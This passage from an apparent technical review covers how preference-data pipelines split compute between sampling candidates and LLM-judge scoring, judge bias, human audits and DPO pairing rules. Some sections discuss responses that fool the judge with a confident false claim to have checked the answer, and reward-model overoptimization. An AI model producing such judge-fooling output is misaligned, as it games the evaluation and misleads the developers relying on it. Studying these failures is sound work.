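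For preference data, the benefit is narrower than the accuracy figures suggest. As long as *a*₁ is positive, the formula gives A a higher probability than B whenever A has more votes. Calibration can therefore change a win to a tie, or the reverse, but it can't switch the winner from one response to the other. It would mainly help a pipeline decide which pairs to discard.

When a judge doesn't reason before giving a verdict, the probabilities of its possible verdicts can replace repeated votes. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that averaging over these probabilities consistently did better than taking the most likely verdict.

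### Choosing which check to run next

Different checks can take very different amounts of compute. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, study candidates that must pass several noisy checks. The aim is to certify as many good candidates as possible within a budget, with a probability of at most α of certifying any bad one. If check *j* takes *c_j* units and the candidate's average score is Δ_j above the pass mark, certifying it takes about

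$$\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\sum_j \frac{2c_j}{\Delta_j^2}$$

Suppose a candidate is 0.3 above the mark on a check that takes 1 unit of compute and 0.1 above it on one that takes 4 units. The two terms are 22 and 800, so certifying the candidate at α = 0.05 takes roughly 2,500 units, nearly all for the second check. The algorithm therefore looks for the candidates that need the least compute to certify. For each one, it runs the check that has the smallest share of the evidence it needs.

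Xue and colleagues tested this on 100 school mathematics questions, with one candidate for each from Qwen3-8B. The first check looked for a readable final answer, the second solved the question again, and the third solved it five more times and took the majority answer. Each check's cost was the number of tokens it used. With small budgets, an even split certified almost no candidates. The algorithm certified more correct answers than an otherwise similar method that ignored the cost of each check. The budget didn't include generating the candidates, and Xue and colleagues leave open how to divide compute between generating and judging.

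*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) applies selective checking to the steps within a solution. Simple rules discard invalid steps, and a learned score is used to choose which of the others go to the judge. On MATH, this was more accurate than majority voting and used 44% fewer judge calls than the methods it was compared with. The reduction in total compute may be different.

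### From right answers to preference pairs

Majority voting has no direct equivalent for most preference data because it relies on many candidates ending in the same answer. Two good letters of apology, for example, will almost always differ. Without a judge, a pipeline for open-ended prompts would have to choose a candidate at random. In the AIME test by Montgomery and colleagues, a random candidate was right 51.9% of the time and the reward model's choice 60.8%, so even a judge that is less accurate than voting can be worth its compute.

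When a mathematics prompt has no known answer, the pipeline can use voting to choose a response with the most common answer and reject one with a rare answer. But the label then reflects only the final answer, while training raises the probability of the whole response, including its reasoning. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, a language model audited 105 certified solutions and rejected the reasoning in 25 that had correct final answers.

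The exponents for candidates and judgments may not carry over to preference data either. A benchmark counts a problem as a failure if no candidate is correct, so extra candidates help partly by producing a first correct answer to a hard problem. A preference pipeline can drop that prompt, which makes extra candidates less valuable. Two other differences make them more valuable, since an open-ended response can often be improved further and a pair also needs a rejected response, which none of these studies tried to select.

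The budgets also differ. The fit for Llama 3.1 8B covers up to 128 candidates with 128 judgments each, or 32,896 units at λ = 2. LLM-jp-4's four candidates, judged once each, would take 12 units at the same λ. With a budget that small, the need for whole numbers of candidates and judgments matters more than the exponents.

A developer making preference data also uses the extra compute only once per pair, and the trained model then answers without any selection. A chatbot that selects among candidates uses the extra compute for every question. Using eight times the compute for a slightly better choice may therefore be worthwhile for training data, provided that the same compute wouldn't do more good on other prompts.

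## What changes when the judge is biased as well as noisy?

Most of the formulas so far treat judge error as random, so averaging enough judgments would recover every candidate's true quality. Real judges also have systematic error, which averaging doesn't remove. Suppose each candidate's systematic error comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_b and is independent of its true quality. The top scorer's expected quality relative to the average candidate is still σ_q ρ(*m*) *e*(*n*), but ρ(*m*) is now the full reliability, σ_q/√(σ_q² + σ_b² + σ_e²/*m*).

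As *m* grows, ρ approaches a ceiling of σ_q/√(σ_q² + σ_b²). The ceiling is 0.89 if σ_b is half of σ_q, 0.71 if the two are equal, and 0.45 if σ_b is twice σ_q. A pipeline can't get more than that share of the ideal gain, however often it repeats the judgment.

### Repeating one judge or asking several

This example again uses a budget of 60 units, with λ = 1 and σ_e = 2σ_q, and adds a bias of σ_b = σ_q. The table gives the gain in units of σ_q. In the last column, each judgment of a candidate comes from a different judge, and the judges' biases are equally large but independent.

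| Judgments each, *m* | Candidates, *n* | No bias | One biased judge, repeated | Different biased judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.14 | **0.95** | 1.06 |
| 4 | 12 | **1.15** | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.15 | 0.92 | **1.09** |
| 9 | 6 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 1.02 |

With one biased judge, the best number of judgments falls from four to three and the gain falls from 1.15σ_q to 0.95σ_q. Going from one judgment to four raises reliability by 58% without bias but by only 41% with it. In the balance condition for the best split, the left side was half of 1 − ρ², which is the share of the variation in averaged scores that comes from random error. Bias makes that share smaller, so the left side becomes

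$$\frac{\sigma_e^2/m}{2\left(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2/m\right)}$$

For fifteen candidates judged three times each, both sides are 0.20.

The loss is larger when judgments take little compute, because that is when a pipeline would otherwise rely on averaging. At λ = 0.05, the best split without bias is thirty candidates judged twenty times each, for a gain of 1.86σ_q. With σ_b = σ_q, the best split is forty candidates judged ten times each, and the gain falls to 1.39σ_q.

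Using different judges recovers much of the loss, because their biases average out along with their random errors. The best split becomes ten candidates with five judges each, which gains 14% more than the best split with a single judge. But real judges share some biases, such as a preference for long responses. If half of the bias variance is common to all judges, the best gain is about 1.01σ_q, and less than half of the advantage over a single judge remains.

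Landesberg found that averaging five scores per candidate instead of using one raised a judge's accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4% on 500 prompts. Rejudging only the top two candidates, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 judgments per prompt instead of twenty. The small gain from repetition is consistent with Guan and Du's tournaments, where using five different criteria helped much more than repeating one question five times.

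### When more candidates make the pick worse

In the normal model, bias never makes a larger pool harmful. Reliability doesn't depend on *n*, and *e*(*n*) always increases with *n*, so even a judge with ρ = 0.1 picks a slightly better response from a hundred candidates than from ten.

More generally, let *g*(*s*) be the average true quality of candidates that score *s*. Adding candidates raises the winning score, so if *g* rises with *s* everywhere, the winner's expected quality rises too. In the normal model, *g* is an upward-sloping straight line. Extra candidates do harm only if *g* turns down at the top, which means the judge's errors grow faster than quality among the highest-scored responses.

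The judge's bias matters even if only a small share of responses fool it. Suppose 1% of candidates contain something that earns a top score, such as a confident false claim to have checked the answer, but have a true quality 2σ_q below average. Suppose also that the judge's reliability on all other candidates is 0.71.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one fools the judge | Expected quality of the pick, in σ_q |
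|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.62 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.77 |
| 11 | 10% | **0.80** |
| 16 | 15% | 0.77 |
| 32 | 28% | 0.51 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.08 |

The best pool size is eleven candidates, and with 64 the pipeline does worse than random selection would. Having the same judge score the winner again doesn't help, because it repeats its mistake. A different check that catches nine in ten of the responses it misjudges would raise the best pool size to about seventy and the gain to 1.43σ_q. Pipelines that sample four or five candidates are well below the best pool size in this example, but one that samples 32 may be above it.

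Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they selected responses more strongly for a smaller model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2025) have since derived conditions for this using a model simple enough to solve. Each answer is a number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. Its loss is its squared distance from the true answer. The judge scores it by its squared distance from the judge's own target, with closer answers scoring higher. The pipeline draws *k* answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/*T*). A high temperature *T* makes the choice nearly independent of the scores, while *T*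 = 0 always selects the highest-scoring answer.

Let Δ_T be the average answer minus the true one, and Δ_R the average answer minus the judge's target. Write *C*₁ = *s*² + 2Δ_TΔ_R, *C*₂ = *C*₁ + Δ_R² and *t* = *T*/2*s*². When *t* is large, selecting from *k* answers changes the expected loss of a single draw by about

$$-\frac{C_1}{t}\left(1-\frac1k\right) + \frac{C_2}{t^2}\left(1-\frac1k\right)\left(1-\frac2k\right)$$

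The first term is the benefit of following the judge and the second is the harm from following it too far. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are positive and *t* is below *t*\* = 3*C*₂/*C*₁, the loss is lowest at about

$$k = \frac43\cdot\frac{t^*}{t^*-t}$$

and rises for much larger *k*. If *t* is above *t*\*, more answers always help.

For example, suppose *s* = 1, the average answer is correct, and the judge's target is 3 away from it. Then *C*₁ = 1, *C*₂ = 10 and *t*\* = 30. At *t* = 10, two answers are best and lower the loss by 5%, while an unlimited number lowers it by only about 2%. At *t* = 20, four answers are best.

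Preference pipelines take the top scorer, which means *T* = 0, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. The danger from extra answers is greater at that temperature. In the example, the top scorer among unlimited answers is the judge's own target, which has a loss of 9, compared with 1 for a single draw. Halder and Pehlevan's simulations also show that the judge has to be more accurate at lower temperatures for extra answers always to help.

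In a 2026 conference talk, Halder and Pehlevan stated the conditions for any kind of response. Selection helps when responses with higher scores tend to have lower loss. Too much selection can hurt when responses with high loss tend to have scores far from the average. The normal model has no peak because this second relationship is exactly zero in it.

Halder and Pehlevan also tested Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as a weak judge, accuracy peaked at a finite number of answers. With a judge trained to check each step of a solution, errors kept falling almost steadily, in proportion to *k*^(−0.187), where *k* is the number of answers. At that rate, halving the error takes about forty times as many answers. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the exponent was −0.063, and halving the error would take about 60,000 times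 as many. Halder and Pehlevan offer these tests as qualitative support and don't give a number of answers that a developer could copy.

### Why agreement within a prompt decides the outcome

In Landesberg's audit of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Only the within-prompt correlation matters for selection, because the candidates all answer the same prompt. Choosing by GPT-5's scores found the best of four candidates on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

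Any score can be written as the average for its prompt plus a deviation from that average. When a pipeline compares four responses to one prompt, the average is the same for all four and cancels, so only the deviations affect the choice. In the audit, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. The overall correlation is therefore

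$$\sqrt{0.74\times0.81}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. A judge that couldn't tell the four candidates apart would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, just by predicting which prompts tend to get good answers.

Easy comparisons inflate the figures too. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each pool, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the ideal gain captured rose from 21% to 67%, even though the judge was no better at telling the other four responses apart. This suggests that a judge can identify a very bad response to reject much more reliably than the best response to choose. Developers should also measure ρ on responses from the model that will generate the candidates.

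Recalibrating the scores doesn't help with selection if it preserves their order, because the winner stays the same, apart from ties. Across five judges, such corrections raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered the share of the gain captured by 0.3 percentage points.

Ties, which made up 67% of GPT-5's comparisons, are easier to fix, because asking it to compare two responses directly forces most of them apart. Landesberg tried both methods on 7,000 pairs:

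| Method | Ties | Share of the ideal gain captured, choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 60% | 21% |
| Direct comparison | 4% | 61% |

The set included 500 very easy pairs, which raise both shares. But on the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied and the reference scores differed, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often detect a difference that its scores didn't show.

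The improvement didn't carry over to a stricter test with four candidates. GPT-4.1-mini captured 26% of the ideal gain by scoring each candidate once, but only 12% by comparing all six pairs, which took 2.4 times as many tokens. GPT-5 captured 80% by scoring and 69% by comparing. These tests used 100 and 40 prompts, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. A reasonable compromise, which Landesberg didn't test, is to score every candidate and compare only those that tie for the top.

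### Rotating among judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured how much judges disagree. Three models each wrote ten conversations for each of 80 MT-Bench questions, and five judges scored each conversation out of ten. A judge's bias varied by up to 1.7 points depending on which model wrote the response. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself first, although the other judges together ranked it last.

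The aim was to estimate each model's average score on the benchmark. If *K* judges come from a pool of *K*_tot and score everything, the error from judge bias has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

where σ_γ is the spread of leniency among judges. More questions and more responses don't reduce it. Using every judge on every response removes it but multiplies the number of judgments. CyclicJudge instead gives the first response to the first judge, the second to the second and so on, so that each judge scores equally many and their biases cancel in the average. With five judgments per question, this lowered the variance by about 30–35% compared with picking a judge at random for each response.

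A preference pipeline shouldn't copy this scheme directly. If a lenient judge scores one candidate and a strict judge scores another, their difference in leniency affects the comparison. These biases cancel in an average over many responses, but not in a choice between two. The same judge or panel therefore needs to score all the candidates for a prompt.

The variances that Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues report make it possible to estimate the difference. For Qwen's responses, the variance was 0.27 between responses to one question, 0.95 between judges in overall leniency, and 1.49 in what remained, which includes each judge's particular tastes. If the quality that all five judges recognise counts as true quality, the reliabilities are:

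| Who scores the candidates for one prompt | Reliability |
|---|---|
| A different judge for each candidate | 0.31 |
| One judge for all | 0.39 |
| Three judges for all, averaged | 0.59 |
| Five judges for all, averaged | 0.69 |

With a budget of 24 units at λ = 1, six candidates scored by three judges each would gain 0.75σ_q, compared with 0.63σ_q for twelve candidates scored by one judge. These estimates are rough. Any bias that all five judges share counts as quality, which makes the panels look better than they are. But some of the remaining variance reflects how strictly a judge treats a particular question, which affects all the candidates equally and so doesn't change their ranking.

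Rotating judges from one prompt to the next is still useful because it prevents one judge's biases from affecting every pair in the dataset. It takes no more compute than using one judge throughout, but it doesn't make any single label more accurate.

A second judge can also review the first one's verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested this on four sets of preference data with prompts designed to make the judge agree with the user. Qwen2.5-72B alone was right 25.5% of the time, and adding a reviewer from another model family raised this to 53.0%. The reviewer recovered most of the accuracy lost to these prompts, but 53.0% is still close to the 50% expected from picking between two responses at random, and each test had only 50 items. The best reviewer for these preferences was not the best one for factual questions, so developers have to choose a reviewer using data like their own.

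### Spending part of the budget on human checks

All these remedies fail when the judges share a bias. *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of automatic judging can then guarantee a correct choice. The paper compares systems, such as chatbots, that each produce many outputs. Suppose the judge gives half of each system's outputs a 0 and half a 1. The first system's outputs are truly worth 0.2 when they score 0 and 1.0 when they score 1, for an average of 0.6. The second system's are worth 0 and 0.8, for an average of 0.4. If the two systems swapped places, the judge's scores would look the same, so any rule based on those scores is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

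Human checks break the deadlock, but a developer has to analyse them with care. If people mostly check outputs that the judge scored low, the average of the checked outputs will be too low. Ao and colleagues correct for this by recording the probability π with which each output was due for a check. An unchecked output counts as its judge score *F*. A checked one, to which a person gives the value *Y*, counts as

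$$F + \frac{Y-F}{\pi}$$

Suppose the judge scores every output from a system 0.8, people would score each one 0.5, and they check one output in ten. The nine unchecked outputs count as 0.8 and the checked one counts as 0.8 − 0.3/0.1 = −2.2, so the average is 0.5, which matches the human score.

Their algorithm, PP-LUCB, works as follows:

1. Run every system at least once. Have the judge score each output, and send it to a person with a probability that never falls below a set minimum.
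2. For each system, calculate the corrected average and a confidence interval that stays valid however long the test runs.
3. Stop if the leader's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit.
4. Otherwise, run the leader and the rival with the highest upper limit, and have the judge score the new outputs.
5. Set the probability of a human check in proportion to the typical size of the judge's error on outputs of that kind, make any checks that are drawn, and return to step 2.

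Step 5 directs more human checks to the outputs where the judge is less reliable. If the judge's average squared error is five times as large in one group of outputs as in another, people should check the first group about 2.2 times as often.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, tested the algorithm with each human check costing as much as twenty automatic judgments. On artificial data with four systems, targeting the checks instead of making them at a constant rate lowered the average total cost from 1,552 to 809. The judge never identified the best system when its bias differed between systems and there were no human checks.

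Results on real text depended on how far apart the candidates were in quality. With three ways of sorting customer-support tickets, the algorithm found the best one in all 40 trials while people checked about 10% of outputs. With six language models on MT-Bench, it found the best one in 32% of trials, because the leading models were close and people weighed their qualities differently from the judge. In a later experiment with more cautious confidence intervals, none of the 1,000 runs had stopped after 2,000 rounds. The guarantee holds, but meeting it can require more human checks than a developer's budget allows.

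The statistical validity doesn't depend on the judge, because the checks are chosen at random with known probabilities. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with judges that scored everything too high, shared most of their errors, or all failed together on 8% of the items. The method's intervals remained valid in each case. Poor judges made it less efficient, but it still needed fewer human labels than the methods it was compared with.

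In these studies, each option is a system with many outputs, so checking one output gives some information about the others. A candidate in a preference pool is a single response, and having a person check it reveals little about the rest of the pool. PP-LUCB therefore suits decisions about the whole pipeline, such as which model should generate the candidates or which prompt the judge should use.

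Human checks on individual pools give a smaller return. Suppose a reward model with a reliability of 0.71 scores eight candidates, and a person then picks the better of the top two without error. In the normal model, this raises the gain from 1.01σ_q to about 1.26σ_q. Sampling sixteen candidates with no human check gives 1.25σ_q and usually costs much less. Human checks are worth more where the judge overrates some responses, because a larger pool makes choosing one of those responses more likely, while a person can catch the error.

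If people can check only some prompts, the gap between the judge's top two scores is a poor guide to which ones to check. Landesberg found that sending the 25% of prompts with the smallest gaps to a more reliable assessor captured only 5% of the improvement over random selection that the best selection would have given. GPT-5, the judge, almost always gave a tied top score, so the gap was nearly always zero. Asking the judge for a confidence interval with each score, and sending the prompts with the widest intervals, captured 26% of that improvement.

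When candidates can be checked against the same reference answer, one label can cover the whole pool. Ao and colleagues compared four configurations on 385 banking queries, where one correct label per query shows which of the four answers are right. The answers differed on only 47 queries, so the other 338 could not affect the comparison. Labeling only from those 47 lowered the average number of labels needed from 222 to 28. In a preference pipeline, a verified solution to a mathematics problem would work the same way, and a prompt whose candidates all give the same final answer wouldn't need one. Essays are different, because a human preference between two of them applies only to that pair.

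### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on what a judge can contribute. They consider a developer who wants to know what share of a model's responses is good, has *n* human labels on randomly chosen responses, and can get as many pass-or-fail verdicts from a judge as needed. Let *r* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The best unbiased method that combines the two is as precise as human labels alone would be with a sample larger by a factor of at most

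$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

This factor is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5, 2.0 for 0.7 and 5.3 for 0.9. More verdicts from the judge can't raise it.

The correlation is lowest when developers most need the judge's help. Dorner and colleagues show that *r*² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the model being evaluated gives a good response. The judge then at most doubles the value of the human labels, so 1,000 labels with the judge are worth at most 2,000 without it. In their experiments, the factor exceeded two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

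The limit is consistent with the much larger saving on the banking queries, because the proof concerns a single model's score and labels chosen at random, while that test compared four configurations and chose which queries to label. The limit applies when a developer wants to know how often the chosen responses in a dataset are truly good and the judge is no better at the task than the generator. It doesn't apply to picking a response from a pool.

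A judge can often agree with people and still not save any human labels. If 90% of responses are good, a judge that passes every response agrees with people 90% of the time, but its verdicts have no correlation with quality, so they save no labels.

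## Does better selection produce better training data?

A pair can have a better chosen response, a wider gap or a more reliable label and still not train a better model. Xiao and colleagues tested directly whether better selection improves the trained model. They enlarged the pool of candidates, paired the highest scorer with the lowest, and trained models on the pairs. This is the usual pairing rule. LLM-jp-4 uses it, and *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, describes it for tasks with definite answers.

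Xiao and colleagues started with two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model generated 5 to 200 responses to each prompt in the public UltraFeedback dataset, and the reward model ArmoRM scored every response once. After DPO training, the researchers evaluated each model on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2, mainly by its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including a follow-up with 400 responses per prompt. The middle column gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores if scores are normally distributed.

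| Candidates per prompt | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 5.5 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.0% |

Increasing the number of candidates from two to five raises the win rate by 13 points, but increasing it from five to 400 takes eighty times as much generation and lowers the win rate by 3 points. A win rate over 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so that drop alone would be weak evidence, but none of the other three models improved steadily either.

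The normal model predicts the opposite, that more candidates give better pairs. With a judge of reliability 0.5, the label on a pair made from the highest- and lowest-scored responses is right about 82% of the time with five candidates and nearly 99% with 200. The chosen response also improves, and the true quality gap between the two responses widens. The normal model therefore leaves out some effect that occurs at the extremes.

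### Which rejected response works best

To find the best pairing, Xiao and colleagues took seven responses from each pool of 200: the highest scorer, the lowest, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained all four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. In most cases the best pairing was a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing gave 48.18%, about 3 points more than the usual rule with five candidates and 5 more than with 200. No pairing left a model worse than it was before training.

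The follow-up with 400 candidates shows the pattern most clearly:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest scorer | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scorer | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two above | 28.4% | – |

When the chosen response is the highest scorer, rejected responses that score anywhere from average to two standard deviations below average work about equally well. Rejected responses work less well when they are nearly as good as the chosen one or are the worst in the pool.

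Xiao and colleagues turned this into a rule that still works as the number of candidates, *n*, grows. In each preference pair, the rejected response is the lowest scorer among five random candidates, and the chosen response is the highest scorer among all *n*. They use the worst of five to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean. On average it is only 1.2 below, but that is still in the part of the table where the values change little. All four models improved as *n* rose from 5 to 200, although the gains tapered off and Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined slightly between 100 and 200. Results with a second reward model also rose and then levelled off.

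The gains are small relative to the compute used. The 49.1% in the table is 4 points above what Xiao and colleagues got from five candidates with the usual rule, but only 1 point above the 48.2% they quote from earlier work with the same model and number of candidates.

### Why the worst response makes a poor reject

Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting to easy contrasts. Highest-against-lowest pairs reached the lowest training loss, so the model learned to separate them quickly and then had little left to learn. They support this with a derivation in which the gap in reward scores grows with *n* until the loss saturates. But the judge's scores don't enter the DPO loss. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, point out that when the frozen copy is the starting model, every pair begins with the same gradient weight, however far apart its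 scores are. Any saturation must therefore come from how fast the model learns a pair.

The table above also suggests that the size of the gap is not the main cause. If scores are normally distributed, pairing the highest-scoring response with one two standard deviations below the mean gives an expected gap of about 5 standard deviations, and so does pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with the lowest-scoring one. Yet the first pairing gave a win rate of 49.1% and the second 39.4%. The lowest-scoring response itself seems to be the problem. Replacing it with a response two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%, even though only four or five responses in a pool of 200 would score below that point.

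There are two likely reasons. The lowest-scoring response may be a decent one that the reward model misjudged, since selecting extreme scores also selects for the reward model's largest systematic errors. Or it may be terrible in a way that has little to do with the task, such as repeating itself or breaking off, so the model being trained learns little from avoiding it. The pairing experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they rank responses only by the reward model's scores. Having another judge read a hundred of the lowest-scoring responses would largely settle the question.

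In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed judge error by using tests to label programs. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Every chosen response was a GPT-4o program that passed its tests, and every rejected response was a program that failed at least one. Even with correct labels, in all 18 combinations they tried, the models programmed better after training with a smaller model's failures than with their own. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%.

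They then degraded the rejected programs step by step. Gibberish of the same length added little beyond what the model gained from more training on the chosen programs. Real programs written for a different prompt worked better than gibberish, as did real programs with their tokens shuffled. Among genuine failures, those the starting model was less likely to write worked slightly better.

An easy contrast is therefore not harmful in itself, since a tiny model's failures should be easier to tell from GPT-4o's programs than near misses are. But a rejected response does need to somewhat resemble an attempt at the task. This makes the second explanation for Xiao and colleagues' result more plausible, but it doesn't rule out judge error, because the responses here were programs and the chosen ones came from a much stronger model.

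Advice on this point has long conflicted. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some researchers maximize the gap while others prefer minimal differences, and it derives an ideal distribution for the rejected responses instead. If the chosen responses are ordinary samples from the starting model π_ref, and π\* is the model that training should produce, the condition it gives amounts to

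$$\pi_l(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, a response that should become ten times rarer is only about 1.26 times as common among the rejects as among ordinary samples, so the ideal rejects look almost like ordinary responses. Pipelines that choose the best of *n* break the assumption about chosen responses, but the result is still more consistent with the flat middle of Xiao and colleagues' table than with searching for the worst candidate.

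### The chosen response matters more

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. Better chosen responses gave consistently better models when the rejected ones were held fixed, but changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference when the chosen ones were held fixed. Raising the quality of both while keeping the gap between them constant also helped.

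They explain this with a formula for the model that would minimize the DPO loss exactly. If the chosen responses follow a distribution π_w and the rejected ones an independent distribution π_l, that model is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Suppose the starting model writes 10% excellent responses, 85% ordinary ones and 5% terrible ones. These shares are 50%, 49% and 1% among the chosen responses, and 5%, 75% and 20% among the rejected ones. With β = 1, the trained model writes excellent responses 64% of the time. If the rejected responses are much worse, with shares of 1%, 15% and 84%, the figure stays at 64%, because the model already avoided terrible responses and the ratio of excellent to ordinary rejects is unchanged. Raising the excellent share of the chosen responses from 50% to 70%, at the expense of ordinary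 ones, increases the figure to 81%. The example shows only the direction of each effect, because real pipelines use β of about 0.01 to 0.1, where the exact minimum of the loss is far more extreme than anything training reaches.

In a separate test of pool size, Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization, each consisting of sampling, rating and DPO-style training. GPT-4o rated candidates from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a response of its own on a scale from 0 to 6. The pipeline then paired every response rated at least 5 with every response rated at least two points lower, or one point lower if a candidate beat GPT-4o's response.

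| Candidates per prompt | Training pairs | Average rating, chosen and rejected | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,733 | 5.87 and 3.39 | 44.9% |
| 3 | 28,346 | 5.84 and 3.41 | 46.0% |
| 5 | 68,524 | 5.92 and 3.44 | 43.9% |
| 7 | 68,819 | 5.79 and 3.35 | 44.2% |

The win rates lie within 2.1 points of each other, a difference that chance alone could produce in single runs. The number of training pairs changed tenfold at the same time, and more pairs meant more training steps, so the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of pool size. A larger pool might not help this pipeline because the thresholds fix the quality of both responses, so extra candidates produced more pairs but not better ones.

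A second sweep varied the minimum rating gap between chosen and rejected responses from one point to five. The average rating of the rejected responses fell from 3.70 to 0.92, while the average for the chosen ones stayed between 5.8 and 6.0. The win rate varied by only 2.4 points, with no trend, although the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. Removing GPT-4o's responses from the pool lowered the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%. Some of that drop may reflect GPT-4o's bias toward its own style, since it also judged the evaluation, and the win rate without length control fell by less than 1 point. All these runs date from 2024.

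### Choosing pairs by their margins

A pipeline can also build a pair for every prompt and train on only some of them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, compared two common criteria. The explicit margin is the gap between the two reward-model scores. The implicit margin is the gap between the trained model's own scores for the two responses, which here were β times the average log-probability per token. Some researchers keep pairs with large explicit margins and others keep pairs with small implicit ones, and the two criteria often disagree about the same pair. Huang and colleagues combine them into what they call alignment potential:

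$$M_{AP} = |\Delta_{\text{judge}}| - |\Delta_{\text{model}}|$$

Δ_judge is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and Δ_model is the same difference according to the trained model. A pair has high potential if Δ_judge is large and Δ_model is not yet large.

Models trained on the top 40% of an existing dataset (about 24,000 pairs), as ranked by any of the three criteria, did better than models trained on a random 40%. Alignment potential did best, beating the random subset on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 for Gemma 2 9B. Choosing ordinary pairs with large score gaps therefore helps, even though searching a huge pool for the largest gap does not. However, the comparison uses equal numbers of training pairs, and the selected subset requires generating and judging 2.5 times as many pairs as the random one.

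Their most useful finding for label quality concerns pairs on which the reward model and the trained model strongly disagree. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the trained model preferred the right one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the formula gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and ranks this mislabelled pair among the best. With absolute values, it gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. When GPT-4 rejudged the top 10% of pairs under each version, it agreed with the reward model's labels notably more often for the version with absolute values. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but its verdicts suggest that the trained model's probabilities can provide a second opinion on labels with very little compute.

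### What a wrong label costs

To measure the damage, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, reversed a random share of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the result, and a reward model compared its responses with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the original labels. They also tested two losses designed for unreliable labels. Their own, RW-DPO, gives each pair a weight between 1 (trust the label) and 0 (reverse it), and lowers the weight only when the model clearly disagrees with the label. The other comes from Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, and treats each pair as a mixture of correct, reversed and tied. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs:

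| Labels reversed | Plain DPO | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
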